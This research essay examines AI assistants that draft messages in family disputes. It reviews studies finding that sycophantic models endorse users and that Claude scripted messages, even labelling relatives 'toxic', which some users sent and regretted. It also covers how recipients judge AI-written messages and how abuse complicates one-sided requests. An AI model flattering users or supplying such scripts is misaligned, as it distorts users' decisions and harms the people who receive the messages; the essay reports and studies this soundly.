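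The company used these patterns to train its next models. It built artificial relationship conversations in which the user criticises Claude's first answer or floods it with one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against its constitution. The company then took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new models the first part as if they had written it, and graded how they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too.

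The improvement is probably real, but its size in everyday use is uncertain. The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary ones. The two models also differed in many other ways, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. An AI model did the grading, although people checked a small part of it. If the rate did halve in ordinary use, from 25 per cent, it would still be one relationship conversation in eight.

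### What agreement does to someone in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether sycophancy changes what people decide. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from Reddit, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each read an AI-written reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in a live chat of eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model set to endorse their actions or one set to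 question them.

Afterwards, all participants rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between participants who received sycophantic replies and those who received the other replies.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
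|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or mechanical tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the stated source detectably changed these two ratings. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The live chat is the best guide to Maya's case, and it produced the smallest effects. Willingness to repair fell by about 10 per cent, compared with 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes. This isn't surprising, since people already have views about their own quarrels. The researchers had also steered people towards fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting them. Someone as angry as Maya might be harder to influence, or might eagerly accept any encouragement.

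Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, which is closer than the ratings to what an assistant's user does. Of those who had received non-sycophantic replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted some fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants wrote the letters themselves, so the AI changed what they said to the other person without supplying any of the wording. The analysis was exploratory, and the letters were a research task, so nobody had chosen to send one.

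The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be part of the explanation. An assistant could therefore influence Maya by talking only about her, without saying anything false about Daniel.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the source, sycophancy most affected the people who thought the adviser was objective. Wan and Hwang's interviewees, who mostly saw AI as a neutral third party, would be in that group.

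### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it, but had no neutral condition. The 25-point difference in the letters could arise because agreement discouraged apologies, because criticism encouraged them, or both. If it was mostly due to criticism, an assistant that agrees with Maya might leave her about as likely to apologise as she was before using it.

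Some evidence suggests that an assistant may not change what the user decides to send. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and Lee worked on both this project and the one whose finding it challenges, so the challenge does not come from a rival group.

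It doesn't overturn the finding either, because blaming someone and being unwilling to apologise to them may not go together. Neutrality is also hard to produce. Cheng's group left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If Maya asks whether she is being unreasonable and the assistant just starts drafting, she may well assume it thinks she isn't.

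The same team found slower changes that could affect Daniel indirectly. After discussing a personal problem with the sycophantic model, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. If Maya feels that she has talked enough, she may not call the friend who would have told her to wait until morning before sending anything.

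Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to do much to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, reused the live-chat design with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, some saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some saw the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being. The two stronger banners lowered trust slightly. No banner reliably changed how right people felt they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship, though the results can't exclude a small benefit. The study didn't retest the original finding, because it had no comparison group that talked to a non-sycophantic model.

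Offering people a choice does not solve the problem either. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and seldom that its advice was better.

All these live conversations used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with instructions that set its attitude. The results show how people react when an assistant agrees with them, and those reactions probably change slowly. They don't measure how often current assistants agree, which changes with each new model.

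### Messages that people sent and regretted

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, including some in which people asked for messages and then sent them. The researchers used AI models to read the conversations and saw only summaries of groups of similar ones. The quotations in those summaries illustrate what users typed but are not their exact words.

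One pattern the researchers looked for was "action distortion potential", which arises when someone hands over to an AI an action that involves their own values. In their example, a person who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write to the council about it, then submits a letter that doesn't reflect what they think. The most common mechanism was complete scripting, in which Claude supplied finished text that the user seemed to adopt unchanged. The most common subject was personal relationships, and the scripts included messages to relatives, partners and people the user hoped to date.

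According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about one conversation in 47 had mild potential for action distortion, one in 113 had moderate potential and one in 6,000 had severe potential. In mild cases, users ask something like "should I send this now?" and keep control. In moderate cases, they hand over some significant decisions or actions, and in severe cases, they hand over many, across different parts of their lives. The rates cover job applications and legal documents as well as family messages, so they don't show how often people ask for help with a quarrel.

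The summaries describe users who asked "what do I say", answered "perfect" and came back for the next line. In one group, Claude told people how many hours to wait before replying to someone they were attracted to. In a group about families, Claude called parents and partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they owed these people nothing, and some users decided to cut off contact. Users objected to scripts more often than to Claude's moral judgments, but most accepted the scripts. This weakens the argument that reading a draft before sending it makes it the user's own, since she may read it only to check that it sounds good.

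The researchers also found signs, in 0.018 per cent of conversations (about 270 of the 1.5 million), that someone had acted on a script and that the action didn't fit their values. One group of roughly 50 people had messaged relatives, former partners or people they were dating with text that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once. In the summary, they say "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked them, and some quarrels got worse.

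The study does not show how often people regret sending such messages. The classifier used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases, so regret was bound to be common among them. A user who sent a drafted apology and made up with her mother would not have appeared in the group. People who regretted a message may also never have gone back to tell Claude, so the true number of regretted messages is probably higher than the study could detect. Nobody knows how many drafted messages people sent without regret.

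Even a very low rate can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day to illustrate the scale of a popular assistant. At that volume, 0.018 per cent would be 18,000 conversations a day, though only some of them would involve a message to anyone.

Conversations with a potential for action distortion got more thumbs up than average, but those with signs that the user had acted got fewer than average. A company that trains its assistant on the first set of ratings will learn that people like ready-made messages, but much less about what happened after they sent them.

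### What the classifiers could miss

The classifier's rating was within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, on a four-step scale from none to severe. This test is generous because a conversation that the person rated mild and the classifier rated moderate counts as a match. The researchers also acknowledge that the summaries weren't always faithful to the original conversations.

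An initial filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This was reasonable because the researchers were studying whether Claude undermines its users, and they didn't think Claude should empower someone with harmful aims. But the filter might have excluded a user who openly asked for help tormenting his sister, and she has more to fear from a drafted message than most recipients do.

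Their definition of harm also leaves out recipients, because it counts a message as distorted only if it departs from the user's values. If Maya sends the polished draft and stands by every word, it would not count as distorted, however badly Daniel takes it. The talk-first draft would count if the assistant quietly gave it to her and she sent it without meaning it, even if Daniel was grateful. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering the user. People who want the assistant to consider Daniel have to take this seriously, because pushing Maya towards kindness can override her judgment, just as agreeing with her can distort it.

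The experiments on sycophancy and Anthropic's two studies measured what users felt, intended and wrote, but collected no data from the other person. The experiments also ended before anyone had sent a message. There is separate research on how recipients judge messages written with AI.

### Whether drafting cools people down

Even so, assistants may be no worse than the alternative, which for many angry people is typing a message themselves and sending it at once. Maya has to explain the quarrel, wait for a draft, read it and decide whether to use it, and each step gives her a chance to think again. Some people in Wang and Luppi's study used an assistant for this purpose, asking it whether their angry draft was too harsh.

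The letters in Cheng's experiments support both this argument and the opposite one. Three quarters of the people who had talked to a questioning model, or read a reply that took the other side, apologised or admitted fault in their letters. If the model caused even part of that, some assistants can make a user's message more conciliatory. But the researchers didn't collect letters from people who hadn't talked to an AI, so the experiments can't show whether either model was better than writing alone.

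AI can also calm disputes when it acts as a mediator. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trades between the two sides. But a mediator talks to both people and isn't trying to win for either, while Maya's assistant hears only from her and writes only for her. Anthropic thinks hearing only one side of a story, together with pushback from the user, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

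*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to drafting. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had a language model suggest rewordings to people arguing about politics. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the reply more polite. Recipients rated the conversation as better, and participants' views on the policy did not shift systematically. This is encouraging for the firm draft, because it suggests an assistant can change how a message sounds without changing what its sender wants. But a political argument is very different from a dispute in which a brother may lose his home, and those suggestions were designed to be courteous, while Maya's assistant will write for whatever purpose she gives it.

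Assistants don't always make writing calmer, either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI models increased the amount of emotional language when they revised essays about self-driving cars, while people who revised the essays themselves hardly changed it. In one example, a model also removed the drawbacks that the writer had mentioned. Essays about cars differ from family messages, but the result makes it harder to assume that an assistant asked to tidy up an angry text will leave its feeling unchanged. The polished draft's line about having carried Daniel for long enough is a change of this kind.

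The argument about slowing down also assumes that drafting is slow, but an assistant can make it quick and easy. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who wrote replies to hostile speech with an AI found the work less mentally and emotionally demanding. That is good for someone who has put off a necessary message for weeks, but less helpful for someone who is furious late at night.

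Whether an assistant calms a quarrel probably depends on what it does before it writes. An assistant that agrees with Maya and produces a text in five seconds encourages her without making her pause, while one that asks what she wants to happen makes her stop and answer. At the end of their warning-label study, Ibrahim and colleagues propose that models interview users about their situation before validating anything, but they haven't tested this. A useful trial would randomly assign people who are angry with a relative to write alone, get a draft at once, or answer a few questions first. It would then show the messages to the relatives, or at least to people standing in for them. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that drafting calms people down is plausible for some assistants and some users, but unproven in general.

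### When Maya asks if she is being unreasonable

Maya's question comes before the draft, and the assistant's answer may affect Daniel more than any choice of words later. A sycophantic reply would go something like this:

> You've been more than patient. Nobody should have to live like this, and you deserve better.

Each sentence is kind, and none mentions Daniel. Together they tell her that the matter is settled. The assistant could sympathise just as warmly and leave the decision open:

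> You've been covering the rent and doing the housework for two people, and you sound worn out. Do you want Daniel to move out, or do you mainly want him to pay and help? I can write either message.

In this reply, the assistant doesn't take Daniel's side or say whether the user is being unreasonable, which it can't judge from her account alone. If she presses for a verdict, the assistant should tell her it can't judge and not give in, even if she is annoyed.

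Someone who thinks the assistant should serve only Maya has good reason to prefer this reply, since an assistant can't carry out her decision faithfully if it has already nudged her towards one. Someone who gives Daniel's interests some weight might have the assistant also ask Maya what he would say if she asked him for the rent tonight. That question is a nudge too, as the first group may object, but Maya can answer it in one sentence, and the experiments suggest that the other person's point of view gets left out when an assistant simply agrees.

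The assistant shouldn't use the question to push for reconciliation. In the imagined disputes in Cheng's experiments, readers thought the participant was at fault, so an apology was usually a good outcome. Maya may have nothing to apologise for, and a user who is afraid of the recipient may be safer if she doesn't try to repair the relationship. If Maya answers that she has thought about it for weeks and wants Daniel out, the assistant can write the firm draft. If she answers that she would be content with the rent and a clean kitchen, she may decide not to send Daniel an ultimatum.

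## How recipients are affected by messages written with AI

Daniel reads his sister Maya's text without knowing how she produced it. He learns that she wants the rent and wants him out by Friday, but he also uses the text to judge things like how angry she is and whether she has really made up her mind. If an assistant chose the words, some of those judgments rest on choices Maya didn't make. The effect on him depends largely on whether he knows an assistant was involved.

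### What a label does to an apology or an accusation

In most experiments, researchers tell people that a sender used AI and then ask what they think of the sender. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they knew the hosts had used AI to write their profiles. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that people saw senders of invitations and condolences as less warm if AI had helped them write. In a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher, which Zhu and Molnar (2025) summarise in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, people thought an apology was less sincere if the sender had used AI, and they were less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

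All these messages were friendly, so the results could mean that people think worse of anyone who uses AI, or just that they treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like. Unfriendly messages can help distinguish these explanations, and Khadpe and colleagues tested some in two studies with 399 people in total.

Participants imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a group that runs neighbourhood events. One of the two organised a fair and the other suggested changes. At the next meeting, people harshly criticised the changed parts. John then sent the participant a text, apologising if he had suggested the changes and blaming the participant if he had organised the fair: "I trusted your suggestions, and now I'm worried." Some participants saw an added line saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". The wording was otherwise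 identical, and ChatGPT had written all the messages.

In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be, each from 1 to 9. If *W* is the rating for a warm person and *C* the rating for a cold one, the message's score is:

*W* / (*W* + *C*)

If someone answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the message scores 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, which suggests that John is warm. A score below 0.5 suggests that he is cold, and a score of exactly 0.5 suggests neither. Khadpe and colleagues call a message more diagnostic the further its score is from 0.5.

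The second study added a message of thanks and a boast, and its 280 participants directly rated how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale.

| John's message | Score, no label | Score, AI label | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Thanks | – | – | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | – | – | 4.08 | 4.31 |

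With the label, the apology on average no longer affected how warm people thought John was. Khadpe and colleagues also conclude that the label makes a blaming message seem less cold. The averages do move in that direction, but chance could easily explain the change for blame in either study. The results do show that the label damages friendly messages more than unfriendly ones, which is hard to explain if people just dislike AI. The studies could have missed a real softening of blame, because each group had only about 30 to 35 people and John's complaint was so mild that the label had little coldness to remove.

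If the explanation is right, a recipient who knows about the AI learns less about the sender from both kind and harsh messages. An apology from Maya would reassure Daniel less, and he would learn less from "lazy and selfish" about whether she despises him. He might be relieved, because he could blame the software for the worst line. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found that people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI was involved. They compared the AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. But if Maya does feel contempt for her brother, he would be wrong to blame the software, and he may go on expecting help from her that she won't give.

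An insult may also hurt just as much when the recipient knows that AI helped to write it. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that believing AI had helped to write a text didn't change how people perceived its tone. This is compatible with the other experiments, since people can find a message just as harsh and still be less sure what it shows about the sender.

Khadpe's participants were fairly charitable about John's reasons. Half of the reasons they gave (73 of 145) were that he needed help finding the right words, and only nine were that he didn't care about the other person. But they also rated him as less competent when they saw the label. It is easy to be charitable when a friend texts about a neighbourhood fair, but Daniel might be less generous to a sister who is throwing him out.

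### When nobody tells the recipient

Most recipients of messages written with AI see no label saying so. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans in November 2024 to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a close friend's thanks or a job application. ChatGPT had drafted all the emails, but Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that AI had written the whole email, and some that it could be either, and told the rest nothing.

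Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score on which 0 is average. Alex scored 0.39 when participants were told he wrote the email himself and −0.94 when they were told he had used AI. Participants who were told nothing gave him 0.43, so they apparently assumed he had written it himself. One participant who knew about the AI said it would hurt that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself".

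The score from people who had been told it could be either was 0.13. If they were averaging the two certain cases according to how likely they thought each was, the probability they gave to AI was:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider a guess of one in five too trusting, because 46 per cent of the same participants had used AI for a message in the past two weeks. But a person who does that once or twice a fortnight still writes most of their messages unaided, so one in five may be reasonable, or even too high, for any single email. People who had been told nothing seemed to ignore the possibility of AI use altogether, which is better evidence of naivety. Participants also thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely to use AI this way than Americans in general, so Daniel would probably not suspect his sister.

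Recipients probably can't tell from the text alone that a message was written with AI. Zhu and Molnar conclude from earlier research that people are largely unable to distinguish AI writing from human writing, and that software can't do it reliably, especially when a person has edited the AI's text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that readers generally struggle unless someone tells them. Relatives have an advantage over strangers because they know how the sender normally writes. A woman whose texts are usually four words long can't easily pass off a balanced paragraph as her own. One recipient in Wang and Luppi's material noticed that her partner's long, emotional messages had all begun to sound the same, but there is no way to count the recipients who never noticed.

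A recipient who doesn't know that AI helped write a message can also draw false conclusions about the sender. In Röttger's main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then received a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63 per cent of the time. About 10,000 other people, who knew nothing about the AI, rated the writers. The AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale.

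Those differences are modest and come from paragraphs about politics, which are unlike family messages, but they suggest how Daniel could misread his sister. Maya may be furious and half hoping that he'll talk her out of it, while the text makes her sound calm and certain. People who write hesitantly are the most likely to be misread this way. The AI made writers who had seemed unsure of themselves sound 18 points more confident, but added fewer than three points for those who already sounded confident. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions they seemed to have, but a warning that it could misrepresent them didn't make them edit more.

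The AI changed how readers saw the writers about half as much when it worked from a writer's full paragraph as when it had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion. An assistant could therefore ask Maya to type what she wants to say, however clumsily, and change as little of it as possible.

Röttger and colleagues also tested trust with real money. Each reader had 20 pence and could send some of it to a writer, who received triple that amount and could return a share. Readers sent about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI, and 2.5 pence more when the AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer. So in the short run, undisclosed help benefits the sender, and the recipient may trust someone who only partly matches the impression the message gives.

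### What happens between people who talk to each other

Experiments with imagined emails leave out the recipient's reply. Hohenstein and colleagues studied real conversations in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023). They gave pairs of people who were texting each other "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that apps offer. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, the suggestions sped up the conversations, made their tone more positive, and sometimes made partners feel closer and more cooperative. But people sometimes thought less of a partner they suspected of using them.

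The same review also reports that negative suggestions made conversations more negative. The suggestions affected the tone even when researchers looked only at what people had typed themselves. If Maya has just read a draft that says she has "carried" her brother, her next message may be harsher even if she writes it alone. The experiment used short exchanges, so this effect is only a possibility in a family dispute.

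Most accounts from close relationships come from the people who used AI to write the messages. About half of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, and half said it had helped. The people it had helped tended to use it less over time because they had learned to say things themselves. These findings are encouraging, but the researchers didn't interview the friends and partners who received the messages.

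Many of the receiving partners in Wang and Luppi's material were unhappy. "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?" one asked. Another had confided in a man and felt tricked when she later found that his replies came from AI. Several reinterpreted months of earlier messages once they found out, much as people do after discovering an affair. Accounts like these over-represent complaints, but they show what upsets the people who mind.

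Not everyone minded. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but the message led to some overdue conversations, and she decided that he had used it because he cared. Another couple, who kept arguing about chores, turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate each side to the other. The woman in that couple said it helped because "neither of us had to be the bad guy". Both partners knew they were using an AI and could give it their side, but Daniel would not know about it or have a chance to give his.

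### Tools that make messages kinder

AI can also help recipients by keeping cruel sentences from reaching them. The best evidence is still Argyle's experiment, in which suggested rewordings improved political arguments for the recipients. Some apps for separated parents do something similar. OurFamilyWizard, for example, has a tone checker that flags hostile phrases before a parent sends them. It leaves the rewording to the sender, so the recipient still reads the sender's own words.

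Other tools let people practise before they talk. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes a system for couples that works in three stages. First, a user uploads screenshots of an argument, and the system estimates how each partner handles conflict, for instance by avoiding it or being hostile. The system then writes a 15-turn quarrel between two people with those styles, and the user labels the damaging remarks. Finally, the user continues the quarrel with a simulated partner while the system suggests rewrites, such as sentences that begin with "I" instead of "you".

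Like the family programmes for psychosis, ConflictLens tries to teach people to speak differently rather than speaking for them, which avoids most of the problems of ghostwriting. But only three experts have evaluated it. All three had advised on its design, and they tried it on a scene from a reality television show. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no feedback from partners and that uploading private conversations should require both people's consent. The system builds its simulated partner from the user's screenshots and scores the user has approved, so a user with an unfair view of their partner could practise with a distorted version of them. Jung and Park (2025) note in *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* that systematic work on conversational agents for couples in difficulty remains limited.

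Nobody has yet shown that these tools improve family quarrels for the recipient. Still, Daniel would probably prefer the firm draft, whoever worded it, to the text Maya would have typed at midnight. If AI help wrongs him, then, the wrong must be something other than the hurt the message causes.

### What an apology or an accusation says beyond its words

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) discusses an invented couple, Jamie and Kia. During an argument by text, Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads its replies and sends them to Kia. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could, and the couple make up. Many people feel that Jamie has done something wrong, and Battisti tries to explain why.

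Kia might object to Jamie using ChatGPT to write the apology even if Jamie had disclosed it, so concealment may not explain the objection. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because nobody blames people who apologise well without effort. Using ChatGPT also doesn't have to mean that Jamie doesn't care, since an insecure person might turn to it precisely because the relationship matters.

Battisti argues that partners owe each other some things that they have to do themselves. You can pay a gardener to mow the lawn you promised to mow, but if your partner's sister has died, you can't pay a psychologist to do the comforting for you, even if the psychologist would do it better. He puts apologies in the same category, because part of an apology's value is that the person who did the harm has done the thinking and feeling behind it. On this account, Jamie fails Kia even if Jamie fully discloses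 using ChatGPT, and even if ChatGPT imitates Jamie's style perfectly.

Weirich (2023) makes a similar argument in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*. Writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so if someone else writes it, part of the thanks is missing. She doesn't think machines are the problem, since people would also be disappointed to learn that a teenager's mother had written his apology, or that a lover had reused a letter meant for an ex.

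An assistant's text arrives in the same chat as everything else Maya has written, and it mentions the unpaid rent, so Daniel has every reason to think the words are hers. This makes it different from a greeting card, which users who defend the practice often compare it to, because nobody thinks the sender wrote a card's printed verse. The comparison does show that second-hand words can be sincere. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about AI, quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that "I'm sorry" is about as unoriginal as a sentence can be but still means something from a person who is sorry.

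The comparison with help from a friend is closer, since people have always shown friends their drafts. Battisti sees no problem with a friend, or an assistant, who asks questions that help you understand your own feelings, or who helps with grammar or translation. He objects when the friend dictates the reply, and he accepts that this makes some ordinary behaviour questionable. This seems too strict, because someone may think about a quarrel for a week, know exactly what they are sorry for and still be unable to write the message. They have already done the thinking and feeling that Battisti cares about, and a friend who supplies two sentences doesn't replace it.

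The harder cases are those in which help with wording also shapes what the user thinks. One user in Wang and Luppi's study couldn't tell whether they were angry or just hurt until they had typed it out to ChatGPT and it had asked them a question. This helped the user understand themselves if the answer was right. But if ChatGPT had simply suggested "hurt" because it sounded better, the partner would have received a message about a feeling that came from the software.

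Philosophers have written more about apologies than about accusations, which matter more in Maya's case. When a sister tells her brother that he is selfish, her opinion matters far more than a stranger's because she has lived with him and, he assumes, has reached this conclusion herself. The line "I have carried you for long enough" presents as Maya's own a judgment she may never have made. Daniel learns something true if she recognises in it what she has been feeling for weeks, but if she keeps it because it sounds good, he comes to believe that his sister sees him as a burden, and he may act on that belief for years.

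This suggests that undisclosed ghostwriting wrongs recipients when it gives them a false belief about something they would reasonably consider in deciding how to respond, such as what the sender feels or is willing to do. Who chose the adjectives usually doesn't matter to that decision. Ghostwriting the demand for rent in the firm draft wrongs nobody, any more than sending a landlord's standard letter does. An apology is different because many people treat the struggle to find the words as part of the proof that the sender is sorry. Hiding the help from such a recipient misleads them even if the remorse is real.

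### Whether telling the recipient puts it right

If the wrong is deception, Maya can avoid it by telling Daniel about the AI when she sends the message, rather than months later. If Battisti is right, telling him isn't enough, because Maya still hasn't done what she owed him. Recipients seem to have some of both concerns. In a 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, which Wang and Luppi cite, more AI involvement made intimate messages seem less authentic, and a short disclosure from the sender only partly offset this.

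Senders also have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a person who didn't mention AI made as good an impression as one who had written the whole message, while a person known to have used AI made a far worse one. A norm of disclosure would therefore penalise honest users unless nearly everyone followed it, and it would be hardest on those who need help most. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for online dating, where some people use AI because of social anxiety or a language barrier. A disclosure rule there has to avoid both shaming them and rewarding deception.

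Disclosing that AI helped write an accusation can make things worse. If Maya's text ended "written with the help of AI", Daniel would learn that his sister had told a company's software about his stay in hospital and then used it to help her insult him. The disclosure would also let Maya avoid responsibility by saying later that the AI had put it too strongly. Both problems disappear if the message contains no insult, and few people would be ashamed to admit that they had help with a fair message about rent.

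What a disclosure says matters as well. In a study of schools in Pakistan, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, found that people took a teacher's disclosure of AI use as information about whether the teacher had checked the work. A classroom isn't a family, but Daniel would probably want to know the same thing. A bare label tells him only that some of the words aren't Maya's, so he has to guess which. If she chose to tell him, she could write:

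> I had help wording this because I kept getting it wrong. I've read it through and it's what I mean.

The disclosure is only worth sending if it's true. To make it true, Maya would have to cut anything from the draft that she wouldn't say to her brother's face, and those cuts would probably do him more good than the disclosure.

A reasonable rule is that Maya needn't volunteer that an assistant wrote her message if it is about money and dates, but should say so, or write the message herself, if she is asking Daniel to forgive or trust her because of it. The assistant can't tell Daniel anything, but when Maya asks it to write an apology, it can mention this to her and offer to help her work out what she is sorry for before drafting it.

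If Daniel replies that the text doesn't sound like Maya and asks whether a computer wrote it, she shouldn't lie, whatever the message was. If she asks the assistant for a reply saying that she wrote every word, an assistant that cares at all about not wronging recipients should decline. The lie would be worse for Daniel than for most people, because he is recovering from an illness that can leave people unsure which of their suspicions are real, and his sister would be telling him that he had imagined something he had correctly noticed.

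## Acting on one side of the story when abuse is possible

If Maya denied using an assistant, she would be telling her brother that he is imagining things, as people who abuse a relative often do. One lie wouldn't make her an abuser, but nothing in her request rules out abuse. She seems to decide who lives in the flat, and her brother depends on her. The same request could also come from a woman whose brother shouts at her and has frightened her into paying his share of the rent. Or neither may be abusive, and both may just be worn out.

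The assistant can't tell from her account alone which of these households it is dealing with. Softening a message from someone trying to get away may help keep her in danger, and writing a forceful message for someone controlling a relative helps with the control.

How convincing the user sounds is a poor guide to who is being abused. Abusers often present themselves as the victim, and in experiments by Harsey and Freyd, people who saw an abuser do this found the real victim less believable and more to blame.

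### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, threats, isolation and pressure by which one person dominates a partner or relative. Evan Stark, whose 2007 book made the term widely known, wanted researchers to look at the freedom a victim loses as well as the number of assaults. Much of this control now happens through phones. A text asking where someone is means little by itself, but it can be part of this control if it comes every hour and a late answer leads to a row. An assistant that helps with one text usually can't see the rest of the pattern.

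Victims of abuse don't always call it abuse. *I Tried Every Single Thing to Invalidate the Fact That He's Abusive* (Bhattacharya, Bishop and Gustafson, 2026) describes coercive control as pervasive but under-recognised, and its title shows how hard a person may work not to recognise it. Someone in that position may tell an assistant that she has been selfish and ask for help apologising, giving an account that is unfair to herself rather than to the recipient.

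### Why a victim may need a short message

Advice for people being stalked, often by a former partner, favours messages that most assistants would rate as curt. Oxford University Press' *Gender-Based Violence* suggests sending one clear message that ends contact, keeping a record of it, and not communicating again. If contact is unavoidable, as it may be for co-parents, the exchange should be short and cover only practical matters. Southwestern College calls sending a single message the "One and Done" rule and gives students a sample text with no greeting, reason or apology.

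Softening a message like this can defeat its purpose. If the message gives a reason, the recipient can dispute it. "I'd like to hear how things are for you" invites a reply from someone who will treat any reply as progress. An apology supports the recipient's claim that the sender was at fault.

But the same concern can also be a reason to send nothing. The Cyber Helpline's *Dealing with cyberstalking* tells victims not to respond, because engaging with a stalker can escalate the situation. Oxford University Press also warns that no one strategy suits every case and that victims have to judge their own. This is practical advice that would be hard to test, since researchers couldn't ethically assign frightened people to send the gentler text.

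Advice to see the other person's side can be dangerous too. *Should I Go To Couples Therapy With My Abusive Partner?*, from the American domestic violence helpline The Hotline, advises against joint counselling because "abuse is not a relationship problem" and counselling can't fix the unequal power behind it. Washington County's *12 Reasons Why Couples Counseling is Not Recommended* adds that focusing on the relationship implies that both people contribute to the abuse, and that involving a counsellor can put the victim in more danger.

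These warnings are about sessions that both partners attend, but part of the reasoning applies to a private chat. In an ordinary quarrel, it is sensible to ask Maya what Daniel would say if she asked him for the rent. But if she has spent years predicting his moods, she has already thought a great deal about how he would react, and the question may reinforce her belief that the solution is to understand him better.

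### An apology to a partner who wants to track her

In *Same violence, different answer*, University of Barcelona researchers Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested how assistants respond to such a request. They wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She had refused, and he was upset. She asks for a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to share her location. In June and July 2026, the researchers sent versions of this message to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

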